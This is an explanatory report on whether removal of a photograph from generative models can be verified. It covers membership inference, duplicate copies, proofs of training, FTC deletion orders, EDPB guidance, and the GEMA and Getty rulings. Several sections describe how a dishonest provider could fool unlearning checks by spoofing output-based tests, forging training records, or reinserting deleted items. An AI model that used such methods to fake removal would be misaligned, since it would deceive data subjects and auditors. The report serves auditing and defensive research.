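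For a single photograph this is weak evidence. A positive result about triples the odds that the photograph was in the training data, and a negative result lowers them by 9 to 14 per cent. Sets of pictures are easier to test. With 30 images, the AUC for telling a training set from an unseen one exceeded 0.95. That could help an artist with a large portfolio, but the woman's forty copies of one photograph don't count as forty separate pieces of evidence.

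Qi and colleagues also report good results on closed generators, including DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, assuming that LAION images were in the training data and using Flickr photographs from 2025 as the unseen ones. Nobody can check that assumption, because the companies have not published their training sets. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent test, which measures whether switching the caption can still lower the model's error, since there is less room for improvement on training pictures. It improved on earlier tests on four datasets, but the auditor must query the model's noise predictions directly, which an ordinary website does not allow. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which introduces another new test, warns that a negative result does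 not prove that an image was left out of training.

### The missing comparison

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that to accuse a company of training on a photograph, an auditor must know how often a membership inference test would flag that photograph in models that never trained on it. Measuring that rate requires training such models, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this for a commercial generator.

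An auditor can't reliably estimate a test's false-positive rate for a particular photograph by trying the test on other unseen pictures. If a photograph happened to get a very low error in half of all training runs that excluded it, a test that flags low errors would be wrong about it in half of those runs. But if no other unseen picture ever got a low error, the auditor would estimate the false-positive rate as zero.

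Choosing better comparison pictures helps only partly. Pictures published after the model's training differ from older ones, as the COCO problem illustrates, and correcting for the differences leaves a test with little statistical power. Some researchers propose comparing a published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that publishing a work can change other material in the training data, even if the work itself is left out. For example, people may repost a published photograph.

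They accept three kinds of evidence: extraction of a substantial part of the item, a watermark added before publication, and a random "canary". For example, a photographer could pick one of 1,000 possible marks at random and add it to a picture before posting it. If a model wasn't trained on that picture, the chance that its error is lowest for the chosen mark is at most 1 in 1,000. The auditor can calculate this without training any models. It is too late to add a canary to the party photograph.

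The objection is much weaker against the July 2026 audit, because Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose the forget sets at random and could run the training as often as they needed. The models that never trained on a given batch provided the missing comparison. An auditor most needs the provider's cooperation, which a better test cannot fully replace.

### When copies stay in the retain set

All these tests assume that a picture is either in the training data or not. If a company removes thirty-one of forty copies of a photograph, whether the photograph is still in the data depends on what the auditor means by "the photograph". *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, calls the membership question "ill-defined" for CIFAR-10 images that have an identical copy elsewhere in the set.

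Suppose a model's error on the party photograph is 0.12 with no copies in the training data, 0.105 with nine and 0.10 with forty. The company perfectly unlearns thirty-one of the forty copies, leaving its model at 0.105. An auditor who follows the formal definition trains reference models on the retain set, which still contains the other nine copies, so their error is also about 0.105. The company passes, even though its model has trained on the photograph. A certificate of unlearning would also be valid, but it would not show that the photograph had been fully removed.

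An auditor who instead uses reference models trained on none of the copies would expect 0.12 and would flag the company's model. This result is more useful to the woman, but it could wrongly suggest that the unlearning method failed when the matching software was at fault.

Missed copies can also distort an audit of the algorithm. If copies of a candidate image remain in the retain set, the model's score for that image hardly depends on whether the random draw included it. The auditor's guesses get worse, the bound on ε falls, and the method looks better than it is. Putting all the copies in the same batch would prevent this, but someone would have to find them first. *Data Duplication* (2025) reports that in small image classifiers, removing one set of images did not necessarily remove the influence of its duplicates.

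Similar pictures can also cause false accusations. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag unseen pictures that closely resemble a training picture. They conclude that these tests can identify a memorised group of similar items but not which of them the model trained on. The friend's second photograph, taken half a second later, could therefore make the test flag the first one even after the company had removed every copy of it. A company could use the same fact to dispute a correct accusation. *DIME* (2026), a theoretical study of membership inference on diffusion models, includes a term for how densely similar training pictures surround the tested picture, and reports that earlier work on these models had no comparable term.

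A positive audit result after a removal is still useful if the company cooperates. The company can search the retain set again for the flagged photograph, using a different matcher and a looser threshold. If it finds copies that the first search missed, the matching was at fault. If it finds neither copies nor closely related images, the unlearning method becomes the most likely cause.

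## Verification when the provider may be dishonest

Most of the tests so far depend on the provider's honesty. The provider runs the model that the auditor queries, returns the answers and keeps the records of what it trained on. It also has a motive to remove nothing, since that saves the cost of retraining. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) add in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* that a model may perform worse after a deletion, which gives the provider a second motive. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* calls the honesty of companies that offer unlearning "often questionable".

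### Checking what happens inside the model

Many checks of unlearning use only a model's outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) tested three such checks, including the membership test LiRA, on models that label images. When the provider tried to deceive the verifier, in about 97 per cent of trials the checks accepted a model whose internal representations had not changed. The checks measure different things, but they all rely on answers that the provider returns, so switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem.

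Zhou and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. The auditor receives the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, and runs both on the same pictures. Special software exposes the numbers that pass between the layers, but not the weights. For each picture, the auditor measures four kinds of change:

- which internal units respond most strongly to the picture
- how far the model's internal description of the picture has moved
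- whether the picture still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference pictures
- whether it has become less similar to reference pictures with the same label, relative to how similar those pictures are to one another.

Any further training can cause such changes, so the auditor needs controls. Zhou and colleagues use an equal number of retained pictures, matched by category when the request concerns individual pictures. For each kind of change, they calculate the gap

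G = average change in the forgotten pictures − average change in the retained pictures

Shuffling the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times shows how large the gaps become by chance. The provider's claim passes the check only if at least two of the four gaps stand out from this chance variation.

In tests on six genuine unlearning methods, including full retraining, the check correctly accepted 98.9 per cent of the results when the request covered a whole category or person, and 94.9 per cent when it covered individual pictures. It also rejected more than 99 per cent of the deceptive submissions. In a test on CIFAR-10, leaving out the controls lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 84.2 per cent for whole categories and from 95.7 to 77.4 per cent for individual pictures.

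One of the three datasets was FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs labelled by identity. Its published rates average 98.8 per cent for removing a person and 95.1 per cent for removing individual pictures. This is the closest test to the woman's situation, but the main tests of individual pictures removed a tenth of the training images at once, and she wants to remove only forty files from billions.

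The check also often fails to detect incomplete removal. When the researchers unlearned only three-quarters of the requested pictures in CIFAR-10, it still accepted the claim in 64.7 per cent of trials. Thirty-one of the forty copies is slightly more than three-quarters, so if a company removed only that many, the auditor might miss the failure even with a complete list of the copies.

Zhou and colleagues tested only models that label images and leave image generators to future work. They also assume an honest runtime, meaning that the software truthfully reports the internal activity of the submitted model. The check doesn't establish that the company's website runs that model. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking the internal changes would take a lot of work, including coordinated changes throughout the model and perhaps a genuine unlearning run to imitate. That is a reason to expect less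 cheating, but not proof that cheating is impossible.

### Markers planted before training

The owner of a picture can also prepare a test that the provider doesn't know about. In schemes such as Athena, which Sommer and colleagues published in 2022, owners add a hidden marker to some of their data before handing it over. A model trained on the marked data learns to respond to the marker in an unusual way. If the model still responds that way after the provider claims to have deleted the data, the provider probably did not delete it.

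Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that such tests are probabilistic and that no theory establishes when they work. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that most cover only a small set of items chosen in advance and nearly all lack robustness.

If the friend had marked the party photograph before posting it, the marker might have survived cropping and resizing in some of the forty copies. If the model had still responded to the marker, that could have revealed copies that the company's matching software had missed.

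In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted existing checks on dishonest providers into two types and found that a provider could pass both while keeping the information it claimed to have removed. Passing such checks is therefore weak evidence of removal if the provider is willing to cheat.

### Why the weights cannot prove removal

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even giving the auditor the model's weights and training records would not prove that the company had removed the photograph.

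Their argument depends on how training programs combine pictures. A program usually processes a small batch of pictures at a time. For each picture it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight would have to change to affect the error. It then applies the average:

w′ = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) ÷ b

In a training step, the new weights depend only on the old weights, the step size and the average gradient of the pictures in the batch. In a model with a single weight, for example, three pictures with gradients of 2, 4 and 6 have an average of 4, and so do two pictures with gradients of 3 and 5. The new weight is the same either way, so nobody can work out from it which pictures the program used.

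A real model has millions of weights, and a substitute batch would have to give nearly the same average gradient for all of them. Thudi and colleagues prove that finding such a batch becomes easier as batches get larger. If individual gradients have variance σ², the average of b independent gradients has variance σ² ÷ b. The probability that this average lies more than ε from the overall mean is therefore at most σ² ÷ (bε²). As b grows, nearly all batches have almost the same average, whichever pictures they contain.

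The proof guarantees little at practical batch sizes. If σ were 0.01 and ε one millionth, the bound would be uninformative unless the batch held more than 100 million images. The experiments are more persuasive. With a small model that recognizes handwritten digits and batches of 1,000 images, some substitute batches reproduced a training step to within about a millionth.

A company could therefore keep its old model and present a false training record that omits the party photograph but is still consistent with the model's weights. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and the one whose block is in the castle wants it back, the builder could give her the other friend's unused block instead. They ask whether that counts as returning her block. The same question arises when a company has several identical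 copies of one photograph.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a company can make an auditable claim only about the process by which it produced the model. This applies to certified unlearning too, since a proven bound is useful only if somebody verifies that the company ran the certified algorithm. An auditor can still use evidence from the model to refute a claim of removal, but cannot infer from the weights that the company never trained on a particular photograph.

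### Near matches and exact matches

The substitute batches in those experiments matched the original training steps closely, but not exactly. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the difference matters. They give conditions that an auditor can check on the weights saved during training. When these hold, no other set of training items could have produced exactly the same weights at that step. The conditions held at every step they sampled, including steps that the earlier method had classed as replaceable. They also found that small errors grow during later training until the final models are noticeably different.

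Demanding an exact match works only if the auditor can repeat the company's calculations exactly. This requires the original hardware, software and random seeds, according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024). Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training on different types of graphics processor can produce different weights, even with the same data order and seed.

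Suliman and colleagues found that, for single training steps, the differences that arise even when a company is honest were usually around 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and reached 10⁻⁶ on a different one. An auditor who tolerates only 10⁻⁸ may therefore reject an honest company's records, while a looser tolerance makes it easier for false records to pass.

The published forgeries mostly failed even a loose test. For CIFAR-10 images, the smallest error was about 10⁻⁴, or 10,000 times the usual difference on the same processor. Forgeries of a model that reads handwritten digits sometimes came close enough to pass, but only in one narrow setting and not reliably. Suliman and colleagues conclude that an auditor who recomputes the training steps can easily detect existing forgeries. A better forgery may be possible, because in theory infinitely many batches could give exactly the same gradient.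 They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding such a batch made of valid images is computationally infeasible.

This makes detailed training records more useful than Thudi and colleagues' argument might suggest, as long as the pictures differ from one another. Suliman and colleagues think the forgeries came closer with digits because most handwritten digits have a near-twin in the dataset. The party photograph has up to thirty-nine near-twins. If two of the files are identical and have the same caption, they give exactly the same gradient, so even an auditor who tolerates no error couldn't tell which one the company had used.

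### Committing to the data before training

A developer can document training with a log called a proof of learning. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which pictures it used in between, and an auditor reruns some of the steps. Thudi and colleagues explain that its designers wanted to help developers prove that a model was theirs. A thief who stole only the finished model would struggle to invent a convincing log, but a provider pretending to unlearn already has a genuine one and would have to change only the steps that used the deleted picture.

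A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for a provider to change its dataset later without detection. Before training, the provider computes a short code from the dataset and publishes it. Changing even one file would change the code, but the code does not reveal the files. The provider can commit to the model's weights in the same way.

The provider then has to connect the two commitments, which it can do with a zero-knowledge proof of training. The proof shows an auditor that the committed model resulted from running a stated program on the committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for models built from decision trees and describes three guarantees. An honest provider can always produce a valid proof, anyone who produces one must know a dataset and a model that fit the claim, and the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or model beyond the commitments.

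Eisenhofer and colleagues built a system for deletion requests out of these parts:

1. The provider gives every item an identifier, hashes it and publishes a commitment to the training list and the model.
2. When the provider adds items, it updates the model with an agreed training program and proves that it did so.
3. When someone requests a deletion, the provider moves the item's hash from the training list to a deletion list. It runs an agreed unlearning program and proves that it carried out both steps.
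4. The provider sends the person a proof that her item is on the deletion list. The earlier proof guarantees that no item is on both lists, so hers is no longer in the training data.

The provider can only add to the deletion list, so it cannot quietly put the item back in a later update. However, the person must check the proof for every later update, or trust an auditor to do it for her.

The value of the proof also depends on the agreed program. If the program retrains the model from scratch, a valid proof is strong evidence that the listed files had no influence on the new model. If it instead uses gradient ascent, the proof shows only that the company ran gradient ascent, which can leave clear traces of the data.

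### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues measured how much computation their method required on a server with two processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. Their main test used 100 items of ten numbers each and made three passes through the data.

| What the provider proved | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Deleting 10 items by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
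| Deleting 10 items by subtracting their recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Deleting 10 items by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a neural network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Approximate deletions take the least computation to prove, but they also have the weakest guarantees. The neural network that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested has about 50 weights. The version of Stable Diffusion in the extraction studies has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images. If proving time grew in proportion to the numbers of weights and training images, the same server would need more than a billion years to produce the proof. This estimate is rough, because Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to make their proofs efficient, and later systems are faster.

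The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving how a model was trained substantially harder than proving that a finished model produced a given output, because training takes many steps, involves randomness and requires far more computation. It describes Kaizen, a system that combines proofs of many training steps more efficiently, as an attempt to make proofs of training practical for modern neural networks.

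Researchers have since extended proof of training to other kinds of model. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) presents one for large language models. In such proofs, the auditor's work grows more slowly than the computation being proved, so the provider does most of the work. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning, but a valid proof doesn't show how well the method removes the data.

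Trusted hardware is another way to prove what a provider ran. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement about the result. The provider could train or unlearn inside it without building a cryptographic proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite a system by Weng and colleagues that uses Intel's version with SISA, the method that retrains only the affected shards. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and outsiders may be able to extract secrets from the protected area by observing how the processor behaves. Eisenhofer and colleagues also list limited memory and the difficulty of using graphics processors, both serious obstacles for a large image generator.

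### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a proof that a program ran correctly may leave the provider some choice over how it ran. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider who chooses the training batches could pick ones that imitate the deleted item's effect. They argue that neither the earlier trusted-hardware system nor the earlier cryptographic one solves this. Their system requires the provider to select batches using random numbers that anyone can verify and the provider cannot manipulate.

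Their system can also remove part of a picture. The provider commits to a hidden grid of ones and zeros that determines which parts of the data the training program uses. The grid could blank out the woman's face in other guests' photographs and keep the rest of each picture. This would help with the likeness claim if someone first found the photographs.

Eisenhofer and colleagues set aside whether the company's website uses the updated model, so the company would need a separate proof for the pictures it serves. They also set aside whether the company has erased the files, so the data claim could be false even if the weights claim had a valid proof.

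### Files and photographs

The most important gap for the woman arises even if the company is honest and its proofs are perfect. The company can prove the following statement:

For every file f on the deletion list, the hash of f is not on the training list.

She wants to know something else:

No file on the training list shows the party photograph.

If a model was trained on forty copies of a woman's photo and the company found only thirty-one, it could send her thirty-one valid proofs of removal for a model still trained on the other nine. Nobody would have cheated, and checking the proofs again would not reveal the problem. These proof systems use cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies.

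In Eisenhofer and colleagues' system, identical copies can count as different items because each has its own identifier. They acknowledge that a dishonest provider could use this to put a deleted item back under an invented user's name. An auditor could compare new items with deleted ones, but an honest user might have the same picture or a similar one. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

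Wang and colleagues use the term "gradient replica" for an item that changes the model in almost the same way as the deleted one. Their main example is a duplicate. If a replica stays in the training data, the deleted item's influence can persist despite a valid proof. Choosing the batches at random doesn't help, because any batch that contains the replica can have this effect.

They propose that the provider also prove how closely each picture's effect on the model matches that of the deleted picture. The system flags pictures above a set similarity as suspicious. This is another form of near-duplicate detection, and the threshold is just as hard to choose. It would probably catch a slightly compressed copy of the party photograph, but a close crop of the woman's face might change the model quite differently and go unflagged. Somebody would also have to decide what to do with the flagged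 pictures, some of which may belong to other people.

A proof could also cover the search for copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the training took place. Auditors can later ask for the result of a calculation of their choice. An auditor could ask the company to compare every picture x in the committed dataset with the party photograph p and prove that

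d(h(x), h(p)) > T

where h is a perceptual hash, d the distance between two codes and T the match threshold. The auditor could then choose a different matcher from the company's and a looser threshold, and know that the company had searched the whole committed dataset, all without seeing anyone else's pictures. This would be a real improvement on taking the company's word for it. The company would have to prove the calculation for billions of pictures, which could be very expensive. And any copy that the chosen matcher missed would satisfy the inequality, so the company could truthfully prove that its search had found nothing.

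## Deletion orders and court rulings on model weights

Proofs of training still take far too much computation for a large image generator, so regulators who want a company to delete a model have had to accept other evidence. In two face-recognition cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for a sworn statement.

### Everalbum and Rite Aid

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users, who could not turn it off, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face-recognition models. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC proposed its order in January 2021 and finalized it in May.

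The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops. On 19 December 2023, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that the company had not taken reasonable steps to address the risks to customers. A federal judge approved the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its own order on 5 March. Rite Aid may not use face recognition in its shops or online for five years.

The table compares the deletion provisions in two FTC cases, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* and *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

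| | Everalbum | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days | All customer photos and videos used or collected for face recognition, within 45 days |
| Face data | Numerical face descriptions of users who had not consented, within 90 days | Any data derived from the pictures, within 45 days |
| Models | Any model developed wholly or partly with Ever users' biometric information, within 90 days | Any model derived wholly or partly from the pictures, within 45 days |
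| Copies held by others | No instruction | Tell recipients to delete them and ask for written confirmation, within 60 days |
| Evidence | A sworn statement for each deletion | A sworn statement, plus any replies from recipients |

Neither provision offers unlearning as an alternative. If a company used the pictures to develop a model, even in part, it has to destroy the whole model. For the weights claim, this is a stronger remedy than any approximate method, because once the weights are destroyed, nobody has to show that a photograph's influence is gone from them. It also makes missed copies much less important. If the woman's company had received such an order, finding one of the forty copies in the training data would have been enough to require the model's destruction, though the other thirty-nine could still be used to train the next one.

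The company has to know which models it developed from the pictures. If engineers start a new model from the old one's weights and train it further on other data, "in whole or in part" seems to cover the new model too, but only the company's records would show the connection. According to the law firm Weil, Everalbum closed the Ever app in August 2020, before the order, and continued working in face recognition under the name Paravision. The company said its latest model used no data from Ever users, but the order did not require a test that could confirm this.

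### What a sworn statement is worth

Neither deletion provision specifies a technical test. To check Everalbum's statements, the FTC can demand further sworn reports and records within ten days of a written request, interview employees, and have its staff pose as customers. The company must also keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance.

A sworn statement has some value even without these powers, because an executive who knowingly lies in one risks prosecution for perjury. That gives the company more reason to be honest than it would have in a press release. But an honest executive can still be wrong. If the company's search found only thirty-one of forty copies and its staff deleted those thirty-one, the executive could sincerely swear that every copy was gone.

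Everalbum stored pictures in users' accounts, so it could search for them more easily than the developer of an image generator trained on web-scraped pictures, which aren't sorted by account. But deleting an account's pictures does not delete every copy of them. If a woman and her friend had both uploaded the same party photograph to Ever and only the woman had closed her account, the order's provision on pictures would have required the company to delete her file but not her friend's.

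If Rite Aid wants to use another biometric surveillance system, the FTC's order requires it to review any tests of how often the system wrongly matches people or fails to match them, and whether the testers worked under realistic conditions. The deletion provision doesn't require a similar review of the search for the pictures and models to be destroyed. The FTC also requires independent assessments of Rite Aid's information security and a yearly certificate of compliance from its chief executive, but neither tests whether a particular picture still exists.

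Rite Aid must send the FTC's complaint and order to others who received the material, tell them to delete it, and forward their replies to the FTC. Government bodies that received pictures are exempt from this step. A company that follows these instructions fully may still not know whether a recipient who never replied has deleted anything.

A company can also comply without deleting everything. Everalbum could keep pictures or models that another law required it to preserve, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, if it described them in a sworn statement and confirmed their deletion once that requirement ended. This exception was relevant because users had sued Paravision over the same photographs. The case settled on 1 February 2021.

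European regulators also rely heavily on what organisations tell them. The IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop* reports that 32 authorities received responses from 764 organisations in a coordinated review of how organisations handle deletion requests. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 carried out fact-finding exercises. The review suggests that deletion requests rarely lead to a technical inspection, though it was not specifically about AI.

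### When a model counts as free of personal data

In the European Union, the woman could ask for deletion under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Whether that right covers a finished model depends on whether the model still contains her personal data. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, the general question. The board answered in December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

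The EDPB rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a different form from the original pictures, and someone may be able to get it out again. A model is anonymous only if both of the following are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

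The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is "insignificant", but it gives no number. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, including the time and money required. They may expect more testing of a model anyone can download than of one only employees can use. A model designed to produce personal data from its training set, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

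The version of Stable Diffusion in the 2023 extraction study would probably not meet this standard. About 63 of the 109 copies had a recognisable person as their main subject. Webster later obtained similar results with far less computation, which weakens the objection that few people would generate 175 million pictures to find the copies.

Unlike the weights claim, the EDPB's test depends on what people can get out of the model, not on what the company trained it on. A model trained on the party photograph could pass if nobody could recover anything about the woman, while a model faithfully retrained without the forty copies could fail because it had learned her face from two hundred other pictures. The test is closer to the reproduction and likeness claims combined, though it applies to everyone in the training data, not just the woman.

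The EDPB considers that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. Regulators can still act against the original training. The woman might therefore win her complaint about how the company used her photograph, while the model trained on it stays in service.

### What a regulator looks for and can order

A company cannot escape the GDPR merely by asserting that its model is anonymous. The EDPB tells regulators to examine how the company chose and filtered its data, what training methods it used to limit memorisation, and whether anyone audited the work. Ideally, the company's file also includes:

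- the web addresses of its data sources
- the ratio of training data to weights, with an analysis of its effect
- measures of how likely it is that someone could identify a person
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results.

The EDPB says tests of a model could include membership inference and attempts to reproduce training data or reconstruct it from the model. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. The EDPB also says output controls may not reduce the risk of direct extraction from the model.

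Zhang and colleagues, in a paper the EDPB cites on inference risks, argue that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on a given item. This matters most to an outsider accusing a company. Under the GDPR, the company must demonstrate compliance, so a regulator doesn't need to prove that a particular photograph is in the weights. If the company's evidence does not confirm that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the regulator can find that it failed in its duty to account for its use of personal data.

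When regulators find a breach, they can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. They have to consider whether the measure is proportionate, given the harm to people, the amount of data, the cost and the technical feasibility, and they may also consider whether retraining would solve the problem. One missed copy of a photograph is therefore unlikely to lead to the destruction of a large commercial model, though a dataset collected unlawfully throughout might lead to it.

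### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) writes in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that, with current technology, a company cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026, and consultation closed on 30 October.

The most specific advice on erasure from models concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation, that a developer collected by accident. The developer should delete the data from the dataset as soon as anyone identifies it. If it appears in the model's outputs, the developer should block it immediately, for instance with a stronger filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. The EDPB writes that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can ever "guarantee deletion of specific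 data from a model". Of the approximate unlearning methods, only certified ones come with a guarantee, and it covers only the listed files.

The board recommends that developers publish a searchable list of the web addresses they scraped, which could help the woman find some of the forty copies. But a developer that has no need to identify the people in its data does not have to act on a deletion request until the person supplies enough information to be identified. For an uncaptioned photograph, she would probably have to give the company a picture of herself.

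The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), updates the criteria that the 2024 opinion told regulators to use. Data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer information about the person. If any criterion is not met, further analysis is needed. Anonymity can differ between organisations, so a model might be anonymous to an ordinary user but not to a company that still holds the training pictures. The EDPB also notes that anonymising data does not necessarily involve deleting the original, so even a model that meets every criterion is not evidence that the images were removed from the training data.

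### GEMA v OpenAI

Copyright law may also offer a route to deletion, because courts can act against unlawful copies. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can count as such a copy.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The case concerned the language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Simple requests had produced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns from the whole training set and do not store particular texts, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

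On 11 November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA. It reasoned that the passages in the model's outputs that matched the lyrics were too long and complex to be a coincidence, so the model had to contain the lyrics. A summary on Mondaq adds that the model's probabilities for successive pieces of the memorised text were often close to 100 per cent. According to the law firm CMS, the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights, because the model could still reproduce them in recognisable form.

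German law has a text and data mining exception that lets developers copy works to analyse them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to memorisation in the model, because a copy that stays in the weights is no longer needed for the analysis.

Lawyers disagree about the court's reasoning. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating accidental memorisation as copying. The blog TechnoLlama questions some of the court's language but agrees that there was a reproduction, comparing weights to other forms of storage that look nothing like the original work. Extraction studies support the court's inference for text that a model reproduces at length, but they don't show that a model contains everything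 it was trained on.

The judgment was not final, and OpenAI announced an appeal, according to the law firm Härting. The Munich court did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which has a separate case about Google's Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court in that case has suggested Google could be liable for outputs that infringe copyright. This suggestion does not settle whether the weights are a copy.

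### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case in which Getty Images, which licenses pictures, accused Stability AI of using millions of photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

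The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an infringing copy into the UK by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights were the product of patterns learned in training and had never stored Getty's pictures. However, she found limited trade mark infringement because some earlier versions had generated pictures with Getty's watermarks.

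Getty argued that making the model had involved copying its photographs, and that this was enough under the UK statute. It did not argue that the weights contained the photographs, so the judge did not have to decide what would follow if someone extracted a particular one from the model. The Munich court described weights very differently, but its main evidence was extracted lyrics.

Both descriptions are partly accurate. Stable Diffusion cannot store all its training images, but it has reproduced some almost exactly, including a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. A court that considered only that photograph would probably find a copy, though it would find none if it considered only a typical training image.

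Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal will not settle every UK copyright question about AI, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. For example, a court could decide what counts as an infringing copy without ruling on training that took place in the UK.

### What the rulings mean for a duty to delete

German copyright law lets owners demand the destruction of unlawful copies if that is proportionate. If the Munich court's reasoning is upheld on appeal, the owner of a memorised photograph could argue that the model is such a copy. UK courts can also order the surrender or destruction of infringing copies, but under the High Court's ruling those powers would not apply to weights that have never stored the work.

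Although the Munich court found a copy of the lyrics in the weights, it granted GEMA an injunction, information and damages rather than ordering OpenAI to destroy its models. A company might try to comply with such an injunction by blocking the lyrics in outputs, but a filter would leave the copy in the weights. If the company changed the weights instead, someone would still need a way to show that the lyrics were gone. Because the court inferred the copy from the outputs, failure to extract the lyrics would be the obvious evidence of removal, but it would be weak evidence.

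The friend who took the party photograph would normally own the copyright, so the woman cannot bring a copyright claim herself. The Munich reasoning would not help the friend either if the model never memorised the photograph. The woman's own rights come from data protection and privacy law, under which it matters less who took the photograph.

### Testing models for illegal images

The EDPB's test and the Munich ruling both depend on someone trying to extract training material from a model. If the material is child sexual abuse imagery, a successful attempt may itself be a crime. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-generated picture that looks like a photograph. A tester whose prompt produced such a picture could be breaking the law, even if they only meant to show that the model was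 unsafe.

Researchers have worked around this by searching the training data, as Thiel did, or by testing for a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with images of children wearing glasses. Neither approach directly tests whether a released model can still reproduce a known abuse image.

In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations as authorised testers, who could check whether a model can generate child abuse imagery. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A tester is legally protected only once the provision is in force and a minister has designated that tester.

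Authorised testing would mainly help establish what a model can do. A model that produces a new abuse image needs better safeguards, but the image does not prove that the model trained on abuse material, because a generator can combine subjects it learned separately. To refute a claim that a particular image has been removed, the tester would have to match an output to that image. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation hold lists of known images, so they are better placed than most auditors to make that comparison.
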